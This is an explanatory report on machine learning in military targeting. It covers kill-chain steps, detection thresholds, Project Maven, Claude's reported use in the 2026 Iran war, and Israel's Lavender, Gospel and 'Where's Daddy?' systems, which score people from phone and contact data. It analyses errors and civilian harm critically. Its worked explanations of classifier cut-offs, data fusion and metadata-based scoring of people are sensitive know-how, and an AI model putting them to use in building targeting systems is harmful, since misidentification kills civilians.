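# AI and facial recognition in military strike decisions, and who answers for the results

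## The steps of a military strike and the places for machine learning

Before an aircraft drops a bomb, people have to notice that something is there, work out what it is, pick a weapon, check the law and get a commander's approval. Afterwards, somebody has to find out what the bomb did. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain, and since the 2010s they have added machine learning to it. Machine learning software learns patterns from many examples, such as photographs with the tanks marked, while older programs followed rules that someone wrote by hand.

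The US military usually divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list began in October 1996, when Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), his line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The wish to speed up this process is older. Channel NewsAsia's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* points out that in the Second World War it could take weeks or months to collect aerial photographs and turn them into a target file. By 2010 the US Air Force faced a newer obstacle because it had more drone footage than its analysts could watch.

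### Planned targets and targets found on the day

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) divides targets by how much time the staff has. Planners choose and review a deliberate target early enough to include it in a plan or a day's flying orders. A dynamic target turns up too late for that but still meets the commander's criteria. *Publication 3-60* warns against equating the two categories with buildings and vehicles, because planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target and may discover a building at the last minute. Strictly, the six steps describe only dynamic targeting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), though most people outside the military use "kill chain" for both. The US services share a fuller manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022),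 but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders know the outline of the procedure better than its details.

Deliberate targeting involves many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a March 2026 article about the US command for the Middle East, relays how Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes the process. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with the munitions on hand, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planning staff turn the result into a war plan, which operations staff turn into orders for units.

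Two further checks in the doctrine depend on the quality of the database. In vetting, the national intelligence agencies help verify the intelligence behind each target. In validation, the staff checks whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, repeating these checks until the strike happens or the target comes off the list. The joint force commander then approves all or part of a ranked list. The process can be slow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula said that during the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria, planners spoke of needing more than 45 days to get one target approved.

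The lawyer's advice rests on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which puts three basic duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives; civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and to choose a method and moment that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, so the actual death toll doesn't by itself prove whether the attack was lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the law also calls for decisions based on all the information available.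 Some people take this as an argument for software that can analyse more of it, while others worry that commanders will rely too heavily on the analysis. A separate body of law covers criminal and state responsibility for breaches.

### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher fires and drives off toward a town. No one had planned to strike the truck, so it is a dynamic target.

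To find the target, analysts search satellite images, drone video and intercepted calls from a district full of trucks. Machine learning can do more at this step than at any other, and its use here is well documented. Software can pick out objects in images, flag unusual activity at a site, and transcribe or translate speech. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) quotes Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, as saying that the service first used AI to help identify targets in "a live operational kill chain" in September 2021. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed in 2026 that his staff were using AI tools to sift data during the war with Iran.

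Translation has a less reassuring record. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described an Associated Press investigation into communications Israel intercepted from Gaza. She said software had misread an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the error.

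Image software gives the analyst a confidence score, a number for how strongly an image matches what the software learned to identify as a launcher. The score often runs from 0 to 1, but 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the object is a launcher unless somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions. Operators set a threshold, and the software raises an alert for anything that scores above it. An alert on an ordinary truck is a false positive, and a launcher that scores too low to raise an alert is a false negative.

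Suppose the district has 1,000 trucks, and 20 of them carry launchers. At a threshold of 0.7, the software flags 18 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the 980 ordinary trucks, or 5 per cent. It has sorted 949 of the 1,000 trucks correctly, which makes it about 95 per cent accurate. But nearly three in four of the 67 alerts the analyst sees are wrong, because ordinary trucks are so much more common than launchers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might reduce the alerts to 12 launchers and 5 ordinary trucks. The alerts would be much more trustworthy, but the software would miss 8 launchers instead of 2.

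No threshold removes both errors unless the scores separate launchers from trucks perfectly, which real images rarely allow. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Someone makes that military and moral judgement when configuring the software, possibly months before the strike. The example also shows that an accuracy figure alone is not very informative. In the same interview, Khlaaf put the reliability of military AI at "30 to 60%" and likened this to indiscriminate targeting. Her figure is hard to interpret without knowing which task she had in mind, which errors it counts and how rare the real targets were.

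Fixing the launcher means establishing where and what it is. An analyst looks for a second source, such as a radar return or an intercepted call from the same spot, and tries to reach positive identification, the degree of certainty the rules require before anyone may treat an object as a lawful target. Software can help by joining records that seem to concern the same object and, when the target is a person, by matching faces. Defense One describes the Pentagon's Maven system as cross-referencing military databases with open sources in this way. If the launcher has pulled into a warehouse, the staff also need to know what the warehouse is used for. An image classifier can't correct an out-of-date database entry about that, because it was trained on how buildings look from above and has no information about who works inside.

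Tracking keeps the launcher in view while other people decide what to do. Software follows an object from one video frame to the next and tries to find it again after it passes behind something. A typical failure would be that the launcher goes into an underpass and the software resumes tracking on a similar truck that comes out. There is less evidence of operational use at this step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, lists Palantir's MetaConstellation as a product that detects and tracks vehicles, which shows that the capability is for sale, but the description comes largely from the company itself.

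In the fourth step, called "target", the staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Lawyers advise, and the commander with the authority to approve the strike decides. In a dynamic case, all this may have to happen in minutes. Defense One lists matching munitions with targets among Maven's core functions, so machine learning reportedly helps with this step too. Software for assessing the risk to civilians looks less mature. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Palantir engineers have demonstrated software that is meant to show whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target, but they did so at a trade show in Washington, which is weak evidence about its use in war.

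Engaging means giving the order and firing. Some of the more appealing ideas for machine learning apply at this step. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes software that would warn the crew when new people enter the target area, since a crew concentrating on the launcher may miss them. It also proposes comparing new images with those used for the collateral damage estimate, to detect changes. Both proposals would need someone with the time and authority to stop the attack.

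During assessment, the military checks whether the strike worked. Software can compare pictures from before and after, and Defense One lists damage assessment among Maven's functions. If the launcher survived, the process starts over. Militaries call the separate inquiry into whether the strike hurt civilians a civilian harm assessment, and software that recognises a collapsed roof cannot determine who was under it.

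### The kill chain as Airwars draws it

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story published in July 2026 by the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, divides the process rather differently. It also has six stages: sensor and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. These were chosen to show where AI systems sit, not copied from any state's formal framework, so four of the six come before the strike and there is no separate stage for choosing a weapon or reviewing the law.

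The story follows Christo, a fictional man of 30 whose phone enters a disused community centre that an army is watching. A text message sent from the phone is in a dialect the analyst can't read, and the duty translator is away. Software translates it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. A scoring system has rated residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy. It treats anyone rated 7 or above as a member, and Christo is rated 7. The evidence includes Facebook posts, six phone calls and three trips near a base. The analyst gets three minutes to review it and confirms the rating without reading all of it. A drone then films people loading crates onto trucks. Software labels the people military-aged males based on their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

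In the Airwars version, each step also depends on the one before. The doubtful translation created the emergency, which left nobody time to question the score. If three steps are each right nine times in ten and nobody checks them, all three are right only about 73 times in 100, assuming their errors are independent, which they may not be. With a threshold of eight, the same evidence would have left Christo classed as a civilian.

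Still, a made-up case can't show how often this happens. The same arithmetic makes a wrong target less likely when the sources are independent and the analyst acts only if they agree, which is why analysts look for a second source. The story up to the recommendation mentions no lawyer, no-strike list or collateral damage estimate. A hurried unit might skip these checks, but a reader who knew only this version would not learn that they exist. The story's makers also have a view on the subject, and the AI Now Institute presents the project as showing militaries "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Airwars states that advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. That is believable for the separate tools, but it is a much bigger claim if it means the whole chain working as it does in the story.

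### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nearly everything the software did in the cases of the launcher and Christo was decision support. A decision-support system sorts data, or suggests and ranks targets, and leaves the order to strike to a person. Proposing a particular person, object or place for approval is called target nomination. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

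Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees, and note that autonomous weapons have also existed for decades. Air defences that shoot down incoming missiles are the familiar example, and they operate within narrow limits that people set in advance. Newer weapons use machine learning for the final approach to the target. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that it says lets a drone hit its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A person may well have already picked the target, so the drone isn't always an autonomous weapon in the full sense. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile has an algorithm that its developers trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues object that this would make less than ten hours of film, though they concede that the developers probably chose the frames with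 care. But the variety of terrain, weather and vehicles in the frames matters more than their running time.

Most reports of AI in decisions about what or whom to strike concern decision support. Examples are Maven; Israel's Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites; and Israel's Lavender, which rates people and is known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. One reason is that armies have far more data than their staff can read, and this slows a strike more than firing a missile at a known location does. Policy also favors decision support. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and Israel states that a human operator must always approve a strike. Unreliable software is also easier to accept as an adviser, since someone may catch the mistake. These reports don't prove that autonomous weapons are rare in practice,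 because much of the field is secret and a small drone that finishes its attack alone may leave little for a reporter to find.

Khlaaf considers the line between the two categories "pretty superficial in practice". She argues that people under time pressure approve what the software recommends because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that a guided missile carries out a decision a person has already made, whereas targeting software produces a judgement that the person used to make. Wood and colleagues think the distinction between the categories matters, partly because the worries differ. With an autonomous weapon they ask mainly whether it is reliable and predictable, and with target nomination they also ask whether people are handing over the decision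 about who might die. They add that software for processing intelligence can make the same mistake as software for nominating targets. Either might mislabel a truck, and the wrong label may reach the commander as a fact in a briefing, several steps after anyone last saw the score.

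## Project Maven: finding objects in images and joining data into targets

Project Maven began as an attempt to get through the drone footage that US analysts had no time to watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon, wanted software to scan the video and mark objects of interest. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the first demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

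Work wanted the software in the field by the end of that year, and Cukor's team got it to Somalia in time. The special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. A low detection threshold would explain both results, because it leads an algorithm to flag more real targets and more false ones.

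Google supplied some of the early algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that pledge less than seven years later. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

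In Kraus's account, the data-analysis company Palantir took on a different job from Google's, though some accounts, such as Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), say it stepped in after Google left. From 2018, Cukor worked with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a platform for displaying the video alongside the detections. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is therefore the government programme, which includes detectors from many companies, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people use them. Press reports often call both "Maven".

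The Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned the platform into a targeting tool through a series of exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) relays Bloomberg's account of a test in the summer of 2020 at a base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. According to Bloomberg, this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

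### From labelled images to a detection

To train an object detector, annotators draw a box around every object of interest in each training image and give it a label, such as "tank" or "launcher". The software repeatedly predicts where the boxes should go and what they contain, compares its predictions with the annotators' work, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. The online encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* reports that the whole training set contains at least 4 million images.

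Developers also need a rule for when a guess counts as right. A common one is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or about 0.43. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5 this is a miss, even though an analyst looking at the screen would probably spot the truck. Published accuracy therefore depends partly on which rule and cut-off the developers choose.

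A typical detector produces many candidate boxes for a new image, each with a label and a confidence score. It removes apparent duplicates and displays the remaining boxes that score above a set threshold. The scores can be badly wrong. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case in 2021, blamed the training data.

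An analyst then accepts or rejects the detection. Manson quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The analyst may be confirming only that the object in the box is a launcher, which doesn't establish whose it is or whether people live next to it.

### Joining the sources and suggesting a weapon

The next step, data fusion, is working out which records from different sources concern the same object. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven taking in satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and electronic communications. Manson counts more than 179 data feeds (GZERO Media, 2026). They include synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. To join two records, software generally compares their positions, times and descriptions, allowing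 for the error in each. A signal located only to within 200 metres may belong to any of the trucks in a car park.

Fusion can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. In the earlier example of the rocket launcher, the detector raised 67 alerts, and only 18 were launchers. Suppose that signals typical of launcher crews come from 12 of those 18 launchers and from one of the 49 ordinary trucks. An analyst who considers only alerts with a matching signal has 13 candidates, of which 12 are launchers. The share of correct alerts rises from 27 to 92 per cent, but the analyst misses the six launchers that had no matching signal.

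The gain shrinks if software ties the signal to the wrong truck, or if two "sources" both go back to the same informant. Merging records can also hide their age, because a ten-year-old database entry may appear on the same map as a video from this morning. Preliminary findings on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated intelligence of this kind.

Once an analyst is satisfied, the object can become a target nomination. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, describes a video of this step that Palantir posted in March 2026. In it, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software identifying potential targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems".

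Maven then suggests a unit and a weapon. According to Stanley, as reported by Klare, it identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action that cover the munitions and the direction of attack. Such software can rule out units that are out of range or lack the right munition and rank the rest, but the ranking depends on the priorities its designers set. For example, the unit that can fire soonest may have a much bigger warhead than one that needs another 20 minutes.

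The platform mainly adds a connection between the detectors and the steps that come after detection. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with at least 21 companies. Besides displaying detections, it sends strike requests up the chain of command, stores damage assessments and limits what each user sees according to role and clearance. Without the platform, Probasco writes, staff did much of this by hand, which left plenty of room for mistakes.

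Probasco classifies the Maven Smart System as decision support. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". The system doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person has to approve each strike. But the 2020 test suggests that making it autonomous might take little more engineering, since it already sent the message to the launcher once soldiers had confirmed the tank.

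### What Claude did in the Iran war

Detectors work on images, but much intelligence is text, such as agents' reports and transcripts of calls. US officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Defense News, as relayed in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Klare says Anthropic's Claude, a language model, was added to Maven in late 2024. A language model is software that learns from huge amounts of writing and generates text by predicting what comes next.

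Press accounts agree that US forces used Claude in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They differ on how close it came to choosing targets. A source who had seen a Palantir demonstration told the BBC that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline). Other sources told the BBC that analysts fed satellite and drone data from Maven into Claude and other language models to help identify possible targets. Lyngaas's sources also said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders.

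Klare says commanders could generate lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. He attributes this to Maven and Claude together, without specifying how much of the work the language model did. Military Times also says Claude drafted legal justifications for each strike, but names no source for this. Defense One argues that Claude made no targeting recommendations. It calls the model an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other parts and made them easier to use, and points out that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model.

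Some of this disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer asks for every missile battery within 50 kilometres of a port, with the most threatening first. Databases and detectors identify the batteries, while the language model turns the request into a search, orders the results and writes a paragraph on each. The language model hasn't found any of the targets, but if the staff have time to consider only the first 20 entries, its ordering affects what they strike. Its summaries can also omit a word like "possibly" from an analyst's report, and no test of object detection would detect that omission.

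The claim about legal justifications would matter most if it is true, because the software would be drafting the reasoning that a lawyer is supposed to check, but the only evidence for it is one unsourced sentence. The other accounts of Claude's role mostly come from unnamed people or outside analysts, so it is reasonably safe to say that it sorted and summarised material for targeting staff, but how far they relied on its rankings is much less certain.

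### The language models in Maven since the Anthropic dispute

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, amid a dispute over limits on their military use. Two weeks later, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and said they would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

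Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing Claude with another model would take minutes, but retraining the users would take far longer. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that Palantir had used Claude to build many of its prompts and workflows, and The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) relays that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Instructions that produce a good summary from one model may work badly with another, so someone has to retest them.

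It is also unclear when the change was complete. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

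On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that it had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some of them described Claude as embedded in Maven. This doesn't quite contradict Michael, since the most recent use may have been outside Maven.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave the latest public answer on 11 October. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his statement that the department now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run on their own computers) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications choose which model to use, Sankar said, so two officers working in Maven may be reading summaries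 from different companies' software. Changing the language model does not change the object detectors.

### How accurate are the detectors?

In the best-known figures, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. Military Times traces all three figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, and describes the bad conditions as poor weather or visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) applies the below-30 figure to desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It cites no separate desert test, so it may be interpreting the older figure.

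These numbers are now out of date. The developers worked in 90-day cycles, according to Probasco, and revised at least one algorithm after soldiers noticed that it did worse when the weather changed. The detectors of 2026 may be much better than those behind the 2024 report, but there seems to be no newer public test.

Even for its time, the 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts. It could be Maven's recall, meaning that it missed four in ten real tanks, or its precision, meaning that four in ten of the objects it called tanks were something else. Only low precision would lead Maven to show analysts wrongly identified objects. The comparison with people also doesn't show how well analysts do with Maven's help, which is how the military says it uses the system.

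A detector's performance in one theatre is a poor guide to its performance in another. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A detector learns whatever separates the labelled objects from their surroundings in its training images, which may include the colour of the ground.

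Camouflage makes targets even harder to identify. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets there because the rest were hidden. He thought it suited large offensives against targets in the open. Many of Iran's fixed military sites may be in the open.

### Claims about speed and scale

The claim that about 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps had shown its cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled targeting for urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency that ran Maven, later said the small team had outperformed the 2003 cell, according to Airwars. But exercises with practice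 targets leave out much of what slows a real cell down, including an enemy who hides among civilians.

Another figure seems to have turned from a goal into a claimed capability. In Probasco's study, army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Airwars reports that Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could already do this. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision.

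The figures for actual wars are lower or count different things. During the war in Ukraine, the corps gave Ukrainian forces what it called "points of interest", which often included a slightly imprecise location for a potential target. Kraus says it passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The claim of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran comes from a Washington Post report, relayed in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. Defense officials said that Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

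The 1,000 are targets that US forces hit, and Maven needn't have found all of them that day, since many may have been deliberate targets already in a database. Military Times says the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in those 24 hours, so a good share of the targets would have come from earlier work. How many targets a force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft and missiles. Retired general Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command before the war, says the command built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Manson gives figures of about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, but these are targets the system could process, and US forces may never attack many of them.

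Sankar's boldest claim is that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming a 40-hour week, that would cut about 4,000 hours of labour to four. Sankar, whose company sells the software, also insisted that AI is not picking the targets. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is 14.4 seconds per strike, so if people are still checking the evidence and the law, they must be doing most of that work outside the four hours he counted.

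## Scoring people from phone, location and contact data

Software can learn to find a rocket launcher in a photograph, but a fighter at home in ordinary clothes looks like his neighbours, so armies search records of whom people call, where their phones go and which chat groups they join. Armies did this before the current systems existed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (May 2026), US forces processed phone metadata (records of calls without their content) during the Iraq war, and the National Security Agency built a program called SKYNET to pick out al-Qaeda couriers by their behaviour.

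Israel's systems are the best-documented case. Lavender rates people, the Gospel suggests buildings to strike, and a tool reportedly called "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a listed person comes home. Much of the public account of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), in which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Two senior officers had described very similar technology before the war, one in a book and the other in a lecture, so the account doesn't rest on anonymous sources alone.

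### Learning from known fighters

Developers train a launcher detector on pictures of launchers and pictures of other things. For a model that scores people, an army has a list of people it believes are fighters, but no verified list of people who aren't. The rest of the population is a mixture of civilians and unidentified fighters.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on a mixture of known positive examples and unlabelled ones. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool of this type in February 2023. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

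Developers first turn each person's records into a row of numbers called features. Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, gave examples in his 2021 book, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He wrote that there could be "hundreds and thousands" of these features. People choose the first ones, and the software later finds its own. The model learns which combinations are more common among the listed fighters than in the rest of the population, then rates everyone else on how closely they match those combinations. The officers told +972 Magazine that almost everyone in Gaza had a rating from 1 to 100.

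A simple version of the mathematics shows where the guesswork comes in. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements are already on the army's list. If the army has identified one fighter in four, the true share of fighters among people with that pattern should be four times as high:

P(fighter | pattern) = P(listed | pattern) / c = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

Here c is the share of all fighters whom the army has already listed. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how many fighters have not been found. If the army had listed half of all fighters, the same pattern would indicate a 40 per cent chance instead of 80.

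The formula also assumes that the listed fighters are typical of all fighters, which is doubtful in Gaza. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people Lavender was supposed to find. A model trained mainly on commanders might miss an ordinary gunman and give a high score to a civilian who often talks to commanders.

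It is not publicly known which version of the method Israel uses. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discusses a paper he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. He describes the rating as statistical similarity converted to a 100-point scale. As with the confidence scores of image detectors, a rating of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance.

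### The training examples and the cut-off

Someone has to decide who counts as a known fighter in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that its examples of fighters included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained this way will tend to give high ratings to other rescue workers, and may do so for civilians with similar habits, such as a volunteer driver who travels toward explosions and takes calls from strangers at night.

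The problem can arise even if everyone on the list is a fighter. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025), a paper on data mining and privacy, points out that the suspects in a training set may share a feature that has nothing to do with why they are suspects. If most of the known fighters came from one neighbourhood, living there could raise a person's score.

Officers then choose the rating above which a person can become a target. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) illustrates the effect of such a cut-off with census records of 30,162 people. The researchers defined 15 flags, such as large capital gains, and raised an alert for anyone with at least a set number of them. The data contained no real targets, so every alert was false.

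If each of 15 flags applies to 10 per cent of innocent people, independently of the others, about 1.3 per cent of innocent people will have five or more flags and 5.6 per cent will have four or more. In a population the size of Gaza's, 2.3 million, lowering the cut-off from five flags to four would add almost 100,000 innocent people to the list. Lavender's rule is presumably more sophisticated, but any rule with a cut-off involves this kind of choice.

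B. said his superiors were constantly shouting for more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began flagging police officers and civil defence workers. If this is right, the length of the list depended on how many targets the army wanted as well as how many fighters there were.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, traces the demand for more targets to the top of the government. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues plausibly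 that AI closed the gap, but the total can't be used to tell how many of the targets came from software.

### How war raises a civilian's score

Sariel gave frequent changes of address as one example of a suspicious feature. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours.

Suppose that in peacetime 30 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of civilians move house in a given year. Moving is ten times as common among fighters, so a move multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by ten. Once war has forced nearly everyone to move, moving is no longer evidence that someone is a fighter, but a model that still used the peacetime figures would multiply the odds by ten for everyone who moved.

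The error grows if the model treats related features as separate evidence. A displaced family may move, lose a phone and join a chat group about food deliveries in the same week. If each event triples the odds and the model treats the three as independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, even though they share one innocent cause. Developers can correct for this by retraining the model on wartime data. It isn't known whether Israel's developers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

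Phone data causes a different mistake because it is tied to a device, which may not be with the person the army wants to find. An officer told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza change phones all the time during war, give them to a friend or a wife, or lose them. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The system also mistook people for operatives with the same name and nickname.

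Family ties can raise a score even when every record is correct. A fighter's brother may call him every day, live at the same address and know many of the same people. Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia who has studied metadata-based targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that relatives and people who work in propaganda or finance have communication patterns like those of combatants. Contact with a fighter can still be useful evidence, and analysts relied on it long before machine learning. But an analyst who knows the two men are brothers can discount their calls, while a model can do so only if its data include the relationship and it has learned that brothers call each other anyway.

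### The at-home alert and the Gospel

To locate people on Lavender's lists, officers told +972 Magazine, they copied the names into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person entered the family home. Strikes usually followed at night, when relatives were in the house. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

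Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but couldn't confirm any other technical details. It argues that phone location is not accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a specific place. Mobile phone masts give only an approximate position, and even an exact position would only locate the phone, which someone else may be carrying.

The alert is also weak confirmation of the score, because both may depend on the same phone. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the fighter's old calls may have put the phone's user on the list, and the alert then goes off when the brother comes home.

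Less is known about the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. The Israeli military says it first used the system in an operation in 2021. The Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military link. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes the directorate around it, made up of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, which the army created to build a bank of targets before a war began.

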